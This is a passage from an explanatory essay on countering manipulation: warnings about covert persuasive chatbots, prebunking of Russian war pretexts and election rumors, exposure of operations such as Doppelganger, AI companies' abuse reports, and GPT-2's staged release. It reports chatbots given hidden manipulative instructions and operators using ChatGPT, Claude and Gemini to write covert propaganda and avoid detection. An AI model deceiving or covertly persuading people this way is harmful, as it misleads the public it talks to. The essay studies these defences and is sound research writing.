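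The experiment also had no honest chatbot, so it could not measure false alarms. A detector that performed as badly as the language model did would flag a lot of good advice, and the evidence on economic misconceptions suggests that people would learn less from that advice.

### Chatbots that nobody announces

In all these experiments, someone who knew about the manipulation could tell the user. A propagandist running a covert chatbot will not display a warning. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that even a law requiring operators to disclose a chatbot's purpose would depend on what they chose to report, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit. These rules could restrain a political party or a company with a reputation to lose, but hardly a foreign intelligence service.

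The hardest case is a chatbot that poses as a person, for example in a comment thread or private messages. An AI label would give the people it talks to new information, but it might still not protect them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite experiments by Boissin and others in which conversations with an AI were about equally persuasive whether people thought they were talking to an AI or a human. To resist, people would probably also have to learn what the account was trying to achieve.

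The content of the general notice should carry over to covert chatbots better than its timing. It worked without naming a topic, a side or a set of instructions, so a newspaper or a school could tell people the same thing in advance. But participants read it immediately before a conversation to which it obviously applied. Someone who meets a covert chatbot has to remember the warning weeks later and suspect, unprompted, that it applies to this friendly stranger. The experiments on warnings don't test this recognition step.

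A browser or phone could avoid the need for detection by showing the general notice above every chat. But most conversations are presumably honest, and the notice could weaken their effect too. Suppose that each of 100 conversations would shift someone's opinion by 10 points, and that 5 of them are manipulative. A notice that halves the effect of those 5 prevents 25 points of manipulation. If it also reduces the effect of the 95 honest ones by a tenth, it prevents 95 points of honest persuasion. The notice makes more sense where manipulation is more likely, such as in unexpected messages from strangers.

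Researchers could measure the effect of publicity alone by separating the warning from the conversation. They could give a random half of their volunteers a news article about persuasive chatbots, then invite everyone a month later to what looks like an unrelated study, where some would talk to a manipulative chatbot and others to an honest one. If the article's readers resisted only the manipulative chatbot, they would have gained a lasting ability to tell the two apart. If they resisted both, the article would have made them generally distrustful. If they resisted neither, they had probably forgotten the article.

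## Announcing false claims before they spread: Ukraine in 2022 and recent elections

Most of the warnings so far concerned a method, such as voice cloning or a chatbot with hidden instructions. An authority can also warn people about a specific false claim before it spreads. The American and British governments did this repeatedly in early 2022, and researchers have tested a similar approach on election rumors in randomized experiments.

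### Russia's pretexts for invading Ukraine

From November 2021, the two governments warned publicly that Russia was massing troops near Ukraine. In January they began announcing pretexts Russia might use for an invasion. According to The Strategist's *Presenting intelligence*, the White House press secretary told reporters in mid-January about a planned false-flag operation, in which Russian saboteurs would stage an attack and blame Ukraine. On 22 January the British foreign ministry (FCDO) published *Kremlin plan to install pro-Russian leadership in Ukraine exposed* (2022), which named a former member of Ukraine's parliament, Yevhen Murayev, as a potential leader and four other former politicians as contacts of Russian intelligence.

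In the best-known announcement, on 3 February, State Department spokesman Ned Price said Russia might produce a propaganda video of a fabricated Ukrainian attack, with fake explosions, corpses and actors playing mourners. He called the video one of several options and said the United States did not know whether Russia would use it (U.S. Department of State, *State Department Press Briefing*, 2022). *Secret Intelligence and Public Diplomacy in the Ukraine War* (Dylan and Maguire, 2022) describes the plan as a deepfake, but Price described conventional staging and did not mention AI.

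Price released no document, recording or image to support the claim. When Matt Lee of the Associated Press asked for the declassified information, Price answered, "I just delivered it." Lee replied that a statement was not evidence, and recalled the false claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war. Price said that the government had to protect its sources and methods. The German broadcaster DW reported that the British foreign ministry also declined to give evidence for its accusations.

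Price added that if Russia didn't go ahead, this would not prove that the plan had never existed. Lee objected that this made the claim unprovable. That is a serious problem, because if no video appeared, the warning might have stopped it, Russia might have chosen another option, or the intelligence might have been wrong. A dishonest government could also exploit this kind of warning. A politician who expects a genuine and damaging recording to leak could announce that a fake is about to appear, and an audience given no evidence can't tell this from an honest warning.

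People therefore have to judge such a warning by who gives it. Hiscoke, Ward and Lomas (2025), in *Trust without knowledge*, found that trust in Britain's intelligence agencies is fairly high, although people know little about them. Earlier polls they review found that people were more doubtful when politicians used intelligence, which is a reason to let someone else deliver the message. According to Dylan and Maguire, from February 2022 a new British government unit paid advertising agencies to spread its prebunks of Russian claims through messengers more credible than official channels. That could make people more likely to listen, but if the messengers don't reveal who is paying them, the government is itself hiding the source of a persuasive message.

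### Officials' claims and the evidence on audiences

Price said the disclosures were meant to deter Russia and, if that failed, to make clear that any pretext was fabricated. Russia invaded on 24 February, but officials then claimed success on the second aim. Richard Moore, head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, said that no amount of disinformation could now disguise Russia's long-planned aggression. *Intelligence Disclosures in the Ukraine Crisis and Beyond*, published in War on the Rocks, quotes President Biden as saying the disclosures had left no room for "confusion or cover-up".

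Dylan and Maguire largely agree that the disclosures undercut Russia's story, but their evidence is mostly the order of events. In December, Germany's new chancellor, Olaf Scholz, seemed to want a fresh start with Moscow. By mid-February, after weeks of disclosures, he was dismissing Russian claims of genocide in eastern Ukraine as ridiculous. But by then he had also received private intelligence briefings, and anyone could see the Russian build-up in commercial satellite images. French officials heard the same public warnings but kept indicating, almost until Russia invaded, that it would not.

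Russia did use forged evidence, and independent investigators quickly exposed it. Dylan and Maguire note that the investigators needed little government intelligence to do so. The earlier warnings may have made them more alert, but the forgeries might have failed without any warning.

Research on ordinary people's reactions to wartime claims began only once the invasion had started:

- Justwan, Baumgaertner and Berejikian (2026), in *The causes and consequences of public misperceptions*, ran survey experiments in the United States on the day of the invasion and two years later. Some false Russian claims could reduce support for sanctions and for military aid to Ukraine, particularly claims that stirred strong emotions. A convincing video of dead civilians might therefore have mattered.
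- *Correcting misinformation about the Russia-Ukraine War reduces false beliefs* (2024) reports simultaneous experiments in five countries, including Russia and Ukraine. Fact-checks reduced belief in pro-Kremlin claims but did not change which side people supported.
- In *Mistakenly misinformed or intentionally deceived*, a survey of 19,037 people in 19 countries, respondents blamed Russian sources for falsehoods much more than Ukrainian or Western ones. How much more depended on their own country's position on the war, so the warnings are not the only possible explanation.

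None of this evidence compares people who heard the warnings of January and February 2022 with people who didn't. The disclosures may have protected the public from Russia's pretexts, but there is no good measure of whether or how much they did.

### Election rumors before the 2024 American vote

Election rumors are easier to study because the same ones return at every election. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested refutations written by GPT-4o on 5,432 registered voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. The refutations addressed rumors that non-citizens were voting in Arizona and Nevada in numbers large enough to decide elections, and rumors about dead or impossibly old people on the voter rolls.

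The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the topics. About nine in ten talked to a chatbot and the rest read articles. The chatbot followed a script that introduced each rumor, gave the facts against it and asked for the person's reaction. A control group got AI-written material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two published articles that made the false claims, and rated their agreement with the rumors from 0 to 10. One to three weeks later, after the election, 4,385 participants answered again. The table shows the difference in points between the prebunked and control groups.

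| | Right after | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in rumors on the assigned topic | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumors on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national vote count | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

After people read the articles, belief in the assigned rumors rose by 0.19 points in the control group and fell by 0.13 in the prebunked group, so the prebunking more than cancelled the articles' effect. The immediate reduction was about the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans, but it was small compared with the gap between the parties. Republicans began at about 7 on the scale and Democrats at about 2.5.

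The gain in confidence was even smaller, and the election result had a much larger effect. After Donald Trump won, Republicans' confidence in the count rose by about a point relative to Democrats'. The prebunking did not significantly change people's confidence that officials would correctly count their own ballot or the ballots in their county.

Linegar and colleagues interpret the effect on the other topic as broader resistance to election misinformation. But both topics concern ineligible people on the voter rolls, and facts about how officials maintain those rolls help refute claims about both. A rumor about hacked voting machines would have been a harder test. Still, the result suggests that a refutation can also protect against claims closely related to the one it addresses. McGuire's students showed less of this broader protection when they faced new arguments in the same sitting.

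About 31% of the people assigned to the chatbot sent it fewer than three messages. The results in the table include them, which makes the figures more realistic for a voluntary service. Without them and the people who only glanced at the articles, the immediate effect on belief in the assigned rumors was −0.46. That comparison is less trustworthy because slightly fewer people engaged with the prebunking chatbot than with the control chatbot, and those who did may have been more open to its message.

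The chatbot did not clearly outperform the articles. But with only 624 people in the article groups, a difference between the two formats would have been significant only if it had reached roughly a third of a point, as much as the whole effect. Articles are cheaper and quick to produce. *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (2024), an earlier study by the same group, found no evidence that human feedback made the AI's articles more effective once the researchers had settled on a good prompt. An election office could therefore answer a new rumor soon after hearing it, although someone would still have to check the facts.

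### Official facts in the United States and Brazil

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested messages that officials had already published. The American messages came from a website where the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) paired each rumor with the facts, and the Brazilian ones came from the country's electoral court. Both sets explained how officials protect elections, for example by certifying voting systems and maintaining voter rolls.

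The researchers ran one experiment before the 2022 American midterms, one in Brazil in February 2023, and one in the United States in January 2023. Except where noted in the table, the prebunking included a forewarning that politically motivated groups were trying to mislead voters.

| | Control | Prebunking |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2022: say Biden rightfully won in 2020 | 71.8% | 75.4% |
| The same, Republicans only | 32.5% | 38.5% |
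| Brazil: confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 63.4% |
| Brazil: believe false claims about the election | 29.4% | 23.6% |
| US, 2023: believe false claims about elections | 19.5% | 12.3% with forewarning, 10.6% without |

The Brazilian experiment took place weeks after supporters of the defeated president, Jair Bolsonaro, stormed Congress over claims of fraud. Most participants in both countries had probably heard such claims already, so these results are partly about correcting existing beliefs. They are therefore more relevant to elections, where few rumors are new, than to a surprise such as the staged video.

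In the first two experiments, another group read statements by allies of the losing candidate who accepted the result. Among Republicans, these statements raised the share who said Biden had rightfully won to 43.8%, more than prebunking did. In Brazil, prebunking did better on most measures. In the United States, some of prebunking's effects on beliefs about fraud were still detectable a month or two later, but the later estimates were too imprecise to show how quickly the effects of either treatment faded.

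The 2023 American experiment tested whether the forewarning itself helped by giving some people the same facts without it. The facts alone significantly improved five of six measures of confidence in elections and beliefs about fraud, while the facts with the forewarning improved none. The two versions differed significantly from each other on only one measure, so this is weak evidence that the forewarning did harm, but there was no sign that it helped. In an analysis the researchers had not planned in advance, the forewarning made the facts less effective at reducing false beliefs among Republicans. The researchers suggest that it reminded Republicans of fact-checkers, whom many of them consider biased.

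This seems to conflict with the chatbot experiments, in which a warning of persuasive intent roughly halved people's change of opinion, but those participants met the persuader moments later and the warning gave them a reason to discount what it said. Carey and colleagues showed people no misinformation after the prebunking, so they had no persuader to discount. In Dartmouth's *Public Trust in Elections Increases With Clear Facts* (2025), Brendan Nyhan, one of the researchers, attributes the success of prebunking to "novel facts about how elections are secured."

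Facts about procedures may also influence broader beliefs more than refuting a single story does. *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections* (Carey, Chun and colleagues, 2024) found that debunking false claims of fraud in Arizona's 2022 election for governor had no effect on broader beliefs about election integrity.

### Whether voters would still believe a true report of fraud

Prebunking election rumors could leave people too trusting rather than too distrustful. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation What Works* (2024), Democratic Erosion's review of tests of nine interventions, concludes that corrections don't make people distrust truthful information. Carey and colleagues likewise found that prebunking made people better at telling true statements about elections from false ones. However, their questions closely followed what people had just read, so someone who believed everything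 officials say about election security would also have scored well.

A better test would include a documented case of fraud. If people who had read the prebunking also dismissed the real case, they would have learned to reject accusations in general. This matters most in countries where the government rigs elections, because it could use the same kind of message to discredit accurate reports in advance.

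### Warnings of AI fakes before a vote

Officials in Taiwan warned voters about AI fakes before the presidential election of January 2024, but no experiment seems to have measured the effect of that warning. The election experiments used written rumors, so their results can't be used to estimate it. A general announcement that fakes may appear is a warning about a technique, and the same kind of warning made Americans more likely to call a genuine clip of Mitt Romney fake.

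An announcement about one expected recording should do less damage than a general warning about fakes. If an election office explains how it knows that this recording is fake, voters have no new reason to doubt other recordings. But the office would have to learn of the fake in time and be right about it, since a mistaken announcement would help a guilty candidate dismiss a genuine recording.

### Nothing to copy, but something to lose

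Announcing a false claim gives manipulators almost nothing to copy. Russia already knew its own plans, and propagandists don't need CISA to tell them they can claim that dead people voted. Election offices can therefore publish the claim, the refutation and the supporting facts in full, but they could not safely do the same with instructions for an unusually persuasive chatbot.

Announcing secret intelligence is different because it can reveal how the government learned of the plan. In 1927 the British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, quoted decrypted Soviet telegrams in Parliament to prove that the Soviet Union was spying on Britain. The Soviet government changed its codes, and Dylan and Maguire write that Britain's ability to read the most secret Soviet diplomatic messages suffered for two decades. Before the 2022 invasion, a former head of the CIA's Soviet division worried that if Vladimir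 Putin knew where his government's secrets were leaking, he might be planting threats there for the Americans to pick up. A warning based on a planted threat could embarrass the government that issued it.

Announcing a claim can also introduce it to people who would otherwise never have heard it. This hardly matters for an old rumor that millions already believe, but the announcement of a planned fake that may never appear could become the main way the story spreads.

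A prebunk of one claim, unlike a lesson about techniques, stops being useful when the manipulator changes the story, as Russia could have done by choosing a different pretext. Facts about how officials check voter rolls stay useful longer because officials can republish them at every election. But someone has to keep publishing them, and Carey and colleagues note that CISA no longer helps states respond to election misinformation.

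This approach is poorly suited to persuasive chatbots. A chatbot can give each person different arguments, all built from selected true facts, so there may be no single false claim to announce. An authority that discovers a chatbot campaign can still reveal who is behind it and what they want people to believe.

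## Exposing influence operations: Secondary Infektion, Doppelganger and AI company reports

The American and British warnings of early 2022 came out before Russia had used its pretexts. More often, investigators discover an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway a public, when it is already under way. Publishing their findings may warn the audience, but the operators can read them too, and may give up, hide better or carry on as before. One Russian contractor collected the coverage to impress its client.

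### Secondary Infektion after 2019

Secondary Infektion is researchers' name for a Russian operation, already active in 2014, that spread false stories, often supported by forged documents. In 2020 Graphika, a company that investigates online networks, traced more than 2,500 of its posts across six years, seven languages and over 300 websites. To stay hidden, the operators typically created an account, posted one story and abandoned the account within an hour, so they never built a following, and almost nobody shared their stories.

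In May 2019 Facebook exposed a small cluster of Secondary Infektion accounts. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, used them to trace the operation across other sites. The operation's output had peaked in the months before Facebook exposed the accounts. It dropped steeply in July 2019 and again in January 2020, and less of it appeared in English. In *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered*, Graphika writes that repeated exposure "may have triggered" the drops.

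The timing fits, since the first drop came soon after the first exposures and the second after another round in November and December. But other explanations fit too:

- The operators may have changed their methods. Graphika counted only posts that matched the operation's known habits, such as single-use accounts and forgeries. Posts made in a new way would have gone uncounted.
- Platforms may have deleted more posts before researchers could record them. Graphika thinks that moderation had already destroyed a significant part of the record, and from May 2019 the platforms knew better what to look for.
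- The operators may have had less to do or less money. They often targeted elections, and the drop in January came a month after a British general election. Graphika could not establish who ran the operation or why, so it can't rule out new orders or a smaller budget.

In the first two cases exposure would still have had an effect, but it would not have persuaded anyone to stop.

The operation posted less after Facebook exposed it, but its only real success came about half a year later, when it leaked apparently genuine documents about trade talks between the United States and Britain. The documents entered mainstream debate just before the British election. Investigators had learned to recognize the operation's forgeries and fake accounts, but these documents were still newsworthy because they appeared genuine.

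The exposure most clearly helped other investigators, who learned the operation's habits from the first reports and found new stories in late 2019 and April 2020. Ordinary readers seem to have needed less help, since Graphika repeatedly found comments that ridiculed the stories or called their writers Russian trolls. Some appeared under a Reddit post from March 2018, more than a year before Facebook's announcement.

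### Doppelganger and the leaked files

Doppelganger, which began in 2022, did not shrink when investigators exposed it. Its operators clone the websites of newspapers such as *Der Spiegel* and *The Washington Post*. A cloned page carries one planted story, but its links lead to the real newspaper. Fake accounts post comments that link to the planted story. Meta publicly attributed the operation to the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Russian public relations firm, in 2022. EU DisinfoLab, a European research group, has compiled a timeline from the many reports that followed.

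In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the firm's internal files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the news site Delfi Estonia. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation who has read the files, described them in a podcast interview, *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). One spreadsheet lists 163 press reports about the firm's work. Staff translated extracts from Western coverage into Russian and pasted in the newspapers' logos, apparently for their client, the Russian presidential administration. Some of the firm's own reports present this coverage before any figures on what the firm had done.

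The firm also made a promotional video for the administration whose first sentence mentions the exposure and the name "Doppelganger". Laine and Morozova (2024), two journalists who covered the leak, describe a video in the style of a film trailer, in which the head of the project wears a camouflage hoodie with "Russian Ideological Troops" on the sleeve.

Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, studied the same files. They conclude that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact and that countermeasures did not have the intended effects. The firm used those countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

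Exposure also exaggerated the role of AI. In September 2024, the US Justice Department seized some of the operation's websites and highlighted Russia's use of "cutting edge AI" in its press release. Rid found one documented use in the leaked files, a June 2023 memo telling staff to redo memes in the style of Monet, Gauguin and Kandinsky. He assumes the firm also used AI for some of its text, but timestamps and mistakes in its records suggest people did most of the commenting by hand.

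The files are good evidence that the firm valued Western coverage, but weaker evidence that the coverage kept it in business, because they show what the firm told its client and not why the client paid. Rid found the firm's claims about its own influence too careless to accept as proof of anything. A government at war might also have renewed the contract without any foreign coverage.

### When the client is the audience

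According to Rid, the firm was proud because its most important audience was in the Kremlin, not in Germany or France. Neither officials in Moscow nor the firm can easily tell whether a comment under a news story has changed a German voter's mind, so a foreign newspaper that calls the firm a threat looks like independent proof of its influence.

He illustrates this with the two Russian operations around the 2016 American election. If nobody had exposed either of them, military intelligence, which hacked and leaked Democratic emails, could still have shown its superiors the enormous coverage of the emails. The Internet Research Agency, which ran fake social media accounts, would have had only unimpressive engagement figures to show. The SDA is in the same position as the Internet Research Agency. Soviet operators used to get forgeries into the news by deceiving journalists, but the SDA imitates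 newspapers and reaches few people by itself, so the journalists who exposed it gave it most of its publicity.

Whether exposure pays depends on what it costs the firm. Suppose a contractor hopes to renew a contract worth V, exposure costs it C in lost accounts, web addresses and staff time, and the headlines raise its chance of renewal by Δp. It comes out ahead if

Δp × V > C

Suppose the contract is worth $10 million and exposure causes $200,000 in losses. The firm then gains on average if the headlines raise its chance of renewal by more than 2 percentage points. Investigators can change this result by taking down more of the firm's infrastructure, which raises its losses (C), or by reporting that hardly anyone read its stories, which should reduce the headlines' effect on renewal (Δp). Reporting low readership may help less than hoped, because the firm can still list a dismissive article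 as press coverage and choose which sentences to translate.

Coverage can also help an operator who wants to frighten the public. Around the 2020 American election, Facebook, now Meta, used the term "perception hacking" for attempts to convince people that manipulation is everywhere, even when the operation behind the claim barely exists. Its standard example was a claim made on the eve of the 2018 midterms by people claiming to be the Internet Research Agency. They said they controlled thousands of fake accounts and could sway the result, and offered about a hundred newly created Instagram accounts as evidence. Journalists who repeated this without checking it would have helped the operators convince the public that manipulation was widespread.

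Perception hacking exploits general distrust. Someone who believes that trolls are everywhere may dismiss a real neighbor's opinion as a bot's. The experiment by Hoes and colleagues showed that ordinary news coverage of misinformation can increase such distrust.

Rid still thinks investigators should expose operations, since too little exposure helps operators as well. In his view, specialists and platforms should hear about every network, but a national newspaper should hear only about those that put someone at serious risk. He also prefers exposure that takes something away from the operators, as when their websites are seized.

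### Sanctions, advertisements and an unexplained pause

The United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned the SDA, which should have cut it off from Western companies. But according to CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025), which draws on the leaked files, Meta's advertising system carried over 8,000 political ads aligned with Russian interests, and the ads kept running after the sanctions. CeMAS (2024), a German research center, found that misleading ads could get through if the advertiser did not label them as political, and that X had left similar posts online after users reported them.

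In *Counter-FIMI* (FIMI stands for foreign information manipulation and interference), a review published by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, Colley (2026) cites findings that the SDA could still use European businesses, including hosting in the Netherlands and advertising services in Ireland. The SDA's survival is therefore little evidence of whether sanctions work when governments enforce them. EU DisinfoLab (2026) has called for coordinated monitoring of sanctions enforcement.

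Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, states that the company's systems now block Doppelganger's ads quickly, typically before anyone sees them. Meta is assessing its own defenses here, and its more favorable account need not contradict CheckFirst, which studied an earlier period.

The same report describes an episode relevant to Secondary Infektion. In late January 2026, Doppelganger's activity on Meta's platforms suddenly stopped. It resumed in March, targeting Hungary before its election, and returned in late May to its usual targets, France and Germany. Meta does not explain the pause. If a major exposé had come out that January, many people would have credited it with shutting the operation down.

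Rid thought the 2024 leak had probably embarrassed the SDA in front of its funders, but the firm has kept the Kremlin as a client. In a newer leak, VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, found Kremlin officials overseeing the SDA's "cognitive strikes" against the West, which included vandalism. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* links the firm to another hoax, citing leaked documents.

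The newer files also suggest that exposure doesn't always help the firm. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translates a planning document in which the SDA reports on a fake think tank and on imitations of Wikipedia that would favor Russia's views. The plans include technical work to hide who is behind the projects. These are the firm's own unverified claims, but it would have little reason to pay for concealment if every kind of exposure helped it. The firm may want to be well known in the Kremlin while staying anonymous in Europe.

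### What AI companies disclose

AI companies can see what the people running an influence operation ask a chatbot to do, which journalists can't. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have all published reports on such abuse. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), a typical report published in June, describes two groups of banned ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. One group wrote posts in the names of ordinary Americans, complaining that data centers were raising their electricity bills. The other criticized American tariffs and technology policy.

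OpenAI published screenshots, hashtags and its assessment of the operators. It thinks the first group worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. It also summarized planning documents in which the operators discussed how to build credible personas and avoid detection on Facebook. But it mostly paraphrased the prompts and documents, and revealed little about how it found the accounts. Meta describes its detection methods only in general terms, but it shares technical indicators, such as the operators' web domains, so that others can search for the same networks.

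The reports disclose techniques in outline, and most of what they reveal is obvious to anyone who works on influence operations. Withholding detection methods makes sense, because operators could use them to hide, but it also means outsiders can't fully check a company's conclusions about who was responsible.

The companies also have their own interests. OpenAI depends on data centers, and in its June report it told Americans that covert Chinese accounts were campaigning against data centers. OpenAI acknowledged that the debate is legitimate and found no evidence that the posts had spread much beyond the operators' own accounts. Even so, such a report gives people an excuse to dismiss sincere critics as dupes of Beijing. Whether an argument is true doesn't depend on whether propagandists repeat it, and these accounts linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices.

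### What operators use AI for

Much of the work is routine. The operators in the June report, who like the SDA had to satisfy superiors, asked ChatGPT for short comments, cartoons, translations, code for managing accounts on several platforms, and help polishing their work reports.

Earlier reports found that operators rarely rely on AI alone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) notes that they combine it with websites and social media accounts and sometimes use several models for different steps. Google had reported in January 2025 that operators used its Gemini models for research, translation and drafting. That April, Anthropic reported that a commercial service also used its Claude model to decide when fake accounts should like, share or comment on other people's posts.

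Automation has since become more common. Meta's August 2026 report describes nine networks in case studies and several more linked to Doppelganger's operators. All of them used generative AI in some form. Some had AI-generated spokespeople who looked the same in photographs and videos. A network from Israel used AI to mass-produce comments that fitted the posts they appeared under. Meta still found the networks through their behavior and technical traces, which AI does not easily disguise.

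The most elaborate recent case is a fake think tank called the International Burke Institute. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), OpenAI explains that it began by investigating AI-generated posts, which led it to the institute's website. The site claimed to have world-famous experts, but 34 of the 36 articles OpenAI checked had been taken from elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name. An article on migration, for example, was attributed to a professor of food science. The institute also published an index of countries' "sovereignty" that flattered Russia. ChatGPT wrote only the posts promoting the site, so AI played a small part in the operation.

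### How many people the operations reached

OpenAI and Meta both report how far operations spread, which helps counter alarming coverage. OpenAI uses the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (activity on a single platform that doesn't spread) to six. It put the June operations in the first category and the fake institute at the lower end of the third. The institute's posts got few views, although Telegram channels connected with the operation generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

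Meta gives numbers of followers and spending on ads. The table shows some of the networks in its August report.

| Network | Facebook Page followers | Instagram followers | Spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| France and Spain, likely for Russian clients | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Israel, for hire | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| Russia, aimed at Ukraine, the Middle East and Africa | 64,600 | not reported | $27,600 |
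| Russia, aimed at the Hungarian election | 15,200 | not reported | $1,400 |
| Russia, the fake institute | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |
| Social Design Agency, aimed at the EU and Ukraine | 1,300 | not reported | not reported |

The SDA is by far the most famous operator in the table and has one of the smallest followings. This suggests that press attention has not matched reach, though Doppelganger's main campaign relies on ads and does not try to build an audience. Follower counts are also a crude measure. Some followers may be fake, particularly in the Israeli network, which used automated accounts to make its main accounts look popular. Real followers may also ignore or reject what an account posts.

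Company reports don't show that covert AI propaganda in general reaches nobody, because companies can report only the operations they catch, and careless operators are easier to catch. OpenAI's February report covered an account linked to Chinese law enforcement that had sought help discrediting Japan's prime minister. Ben Nimmo, who leads such investigations at OpenAI, called the wider program "large scale, resource intensive and sustained", according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). The program favored Chinese models running on the operators' own computers, where no AI company can monitor their use. If exposure drives more operators to such models, future reports will show less abuse even if the amount of abuse hasn't fallen.

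### Changing methods after being named

The best-documented change of methods comes from Stop News, OpenAI's name for an operation that it traced to Russia and thinks a marketing company ran. When OpenAI and Meta exposed it in 2024, it was producing unusually many AI-generated images for fake news outlets aimed at Africa and Britain. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the operators returned with few images and more short videos, some presented by an AI-generated newsreader. VIGINUM, the French government agency that tracks foreign online interference, also found that the operation's use of AI images had fallen drastically since the two companies published their reports.

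The change is probably real, since two observers with different information agree on it. Its cause is less certain. Video-generation tools improved a great deal that year, so a marketing company might have switched to video anyway. The operators also kept using the names of outlets that OpenAI had already exposed, which suggests that they did not expect their readers to have heard about the exposure.

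Their audience stayed small. The main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. One video got 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared the videos. OpenAI lowered its original rating of the operation from the third category to the second after VIGINUM and other researchers showed that its apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictitious. In its first report, OpenAI had believed some of the operators' false claims, as some Western analysts did with Doppelganger.

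Doppelganger has changed too. By late 2024 it was running ads with only a picture and a few words, and no link to a website. In 2026 its operators added smaller campaigns aimed at Armenia, Moldova and the United States. Meta attributes this to constant pressure from its defenses, which it believes also lowers the quality of the campaigns. The pressure Meta describes is mostly automated blocking, which would work just as well without any publicity.

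Publication helps other investigators, as it did with Secondary Infektion, but they don't always need a public report. Meta found and removed the fake institute's accounts after OpenAI passed on information. Sharing information privately also avoids creating headlines that a contractor could show its client.

### Which countermeasures have evidence behind them

Colley's review for the NATO center covers English-language research since 2016. He finds the strongest evidence for fact-checking, media literacy, prebunking and inoculation. He finds that measures against the operators, such as removing accounts, sanctions and prosecution, can slow an operation and raise its costs, but there is little sign that they deter anyone. Doppelganger and Spamouflage, a large Chinese operation, both continued on a large scale after major removals. He thinks both received far more attention than their impact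 warranted.

As Colley points out, the ranking partly reflects what is easy to study, and well-studied measures don't necessarily work well. In the experiments on short videos and the *Bad News* game, some effects vanished within days and some players mainly became more distrustful. Some measures against operators have had large, visible effects. When the EU banned the Russian state broadcaster RT in March 2022, visits to its site from search engines fell by 100% and from social media by 70%. But total traffic fell by only 18%, and RT gradually got round the ban by putting copies of its site at other addresses.

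Deterrence is harder to judge because operators who give up rarely explain why. Colley argues that governments should still be willing to act against operators directly, since anything that makes manipulation more expensive makes it less worthwhile. The argument is reasonable, but it rests more on logic than on evidence, and it assumes that whoever decides to continue bears the costs. Losing accounts may bother a contractor but not the government that pays it.

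Public attribution is useful even if headlines deter nobody, because governments need evidence of who is responsible before they can impose sanctions or bring charges, and platforms need evidence of deception before they remove a network. But an accusation can fail to convince people in countries friendly with the accused government, and it can look partisan. In Taiwan, the main opposition party accuses the government of hypocrisy for acting against Chinese influence but not American influence.

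Platforms could test how publicity affects operators by choosing at random which of the smaller networks they remove to announce and which to report only to other investigators. If the announced networks returned later or less often than the others, publicity would have added to the effect of removal. If they returned sooner, the SDA's pride in its press coverage would seem less unusual. Platforms publicized over 350 removals between 2018 and 2021, so together they could collect enough cases within a few years. As with the figures on Secondary Infektion, though, an operator who returned in a better disguise would look like one who had given up.

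## What publication gives a manipulator: GPT-2 and two persuasion experiments of 2025

Reports on influence operations mostly describe methods that manipulators already use. Manipulators can also learn from persuasion research which methods work, something they may have trouble finding out themselves. Researchers can measure changes in opinion that a contractor such as the Social Design Agency can't, and they then have to decide how much of their findings to publish.

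### GPT-2 and the nine-month release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abusive posts. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest in November.

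According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI hoped the delay would let its staff study the risks of each version before releasing the next, and let other researchers work on defenses. It also hoped the public would get used to the idea that it was now "prudent to mistrust everything they read a little more". OpenAI therefore expected people to need some extra general distrust as well as better discernment.

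Within days of the decision, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. Critics thought the model was nothing special and suspected that OpenAI wanted media attention.

Withholding GPT-2 did not stop others from building it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had yet released a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, who had built one at the Technical University of Munich, decided not to publish it after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs, partly to show how easy GPT-2 was to replicate.

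OpenAI also gave four outside organizations access to the larger versions for research. By November, it and its partners had learned three things that bear on publication:

- People found the text credible. Researchers at Cornell University had people rate news stories by GPT-2, and the three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. OpenAI gave the small last step as a reason to release the largest version.
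- Software could detect the largest version's text about 95% of the time, which is less useful than it sounds. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts come from GPT-2, and a detector is right about 95% of both kinds. It catches 95 of the 100 but also flags 495 posts by humans. OpenAI thought a working system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more.
- There was talk of misuse but no sign that anyone had acted on it. Solaiman and colleagues think media attention prompted the talk, which had declined by May, and the people involved seemed to know little about the technology.

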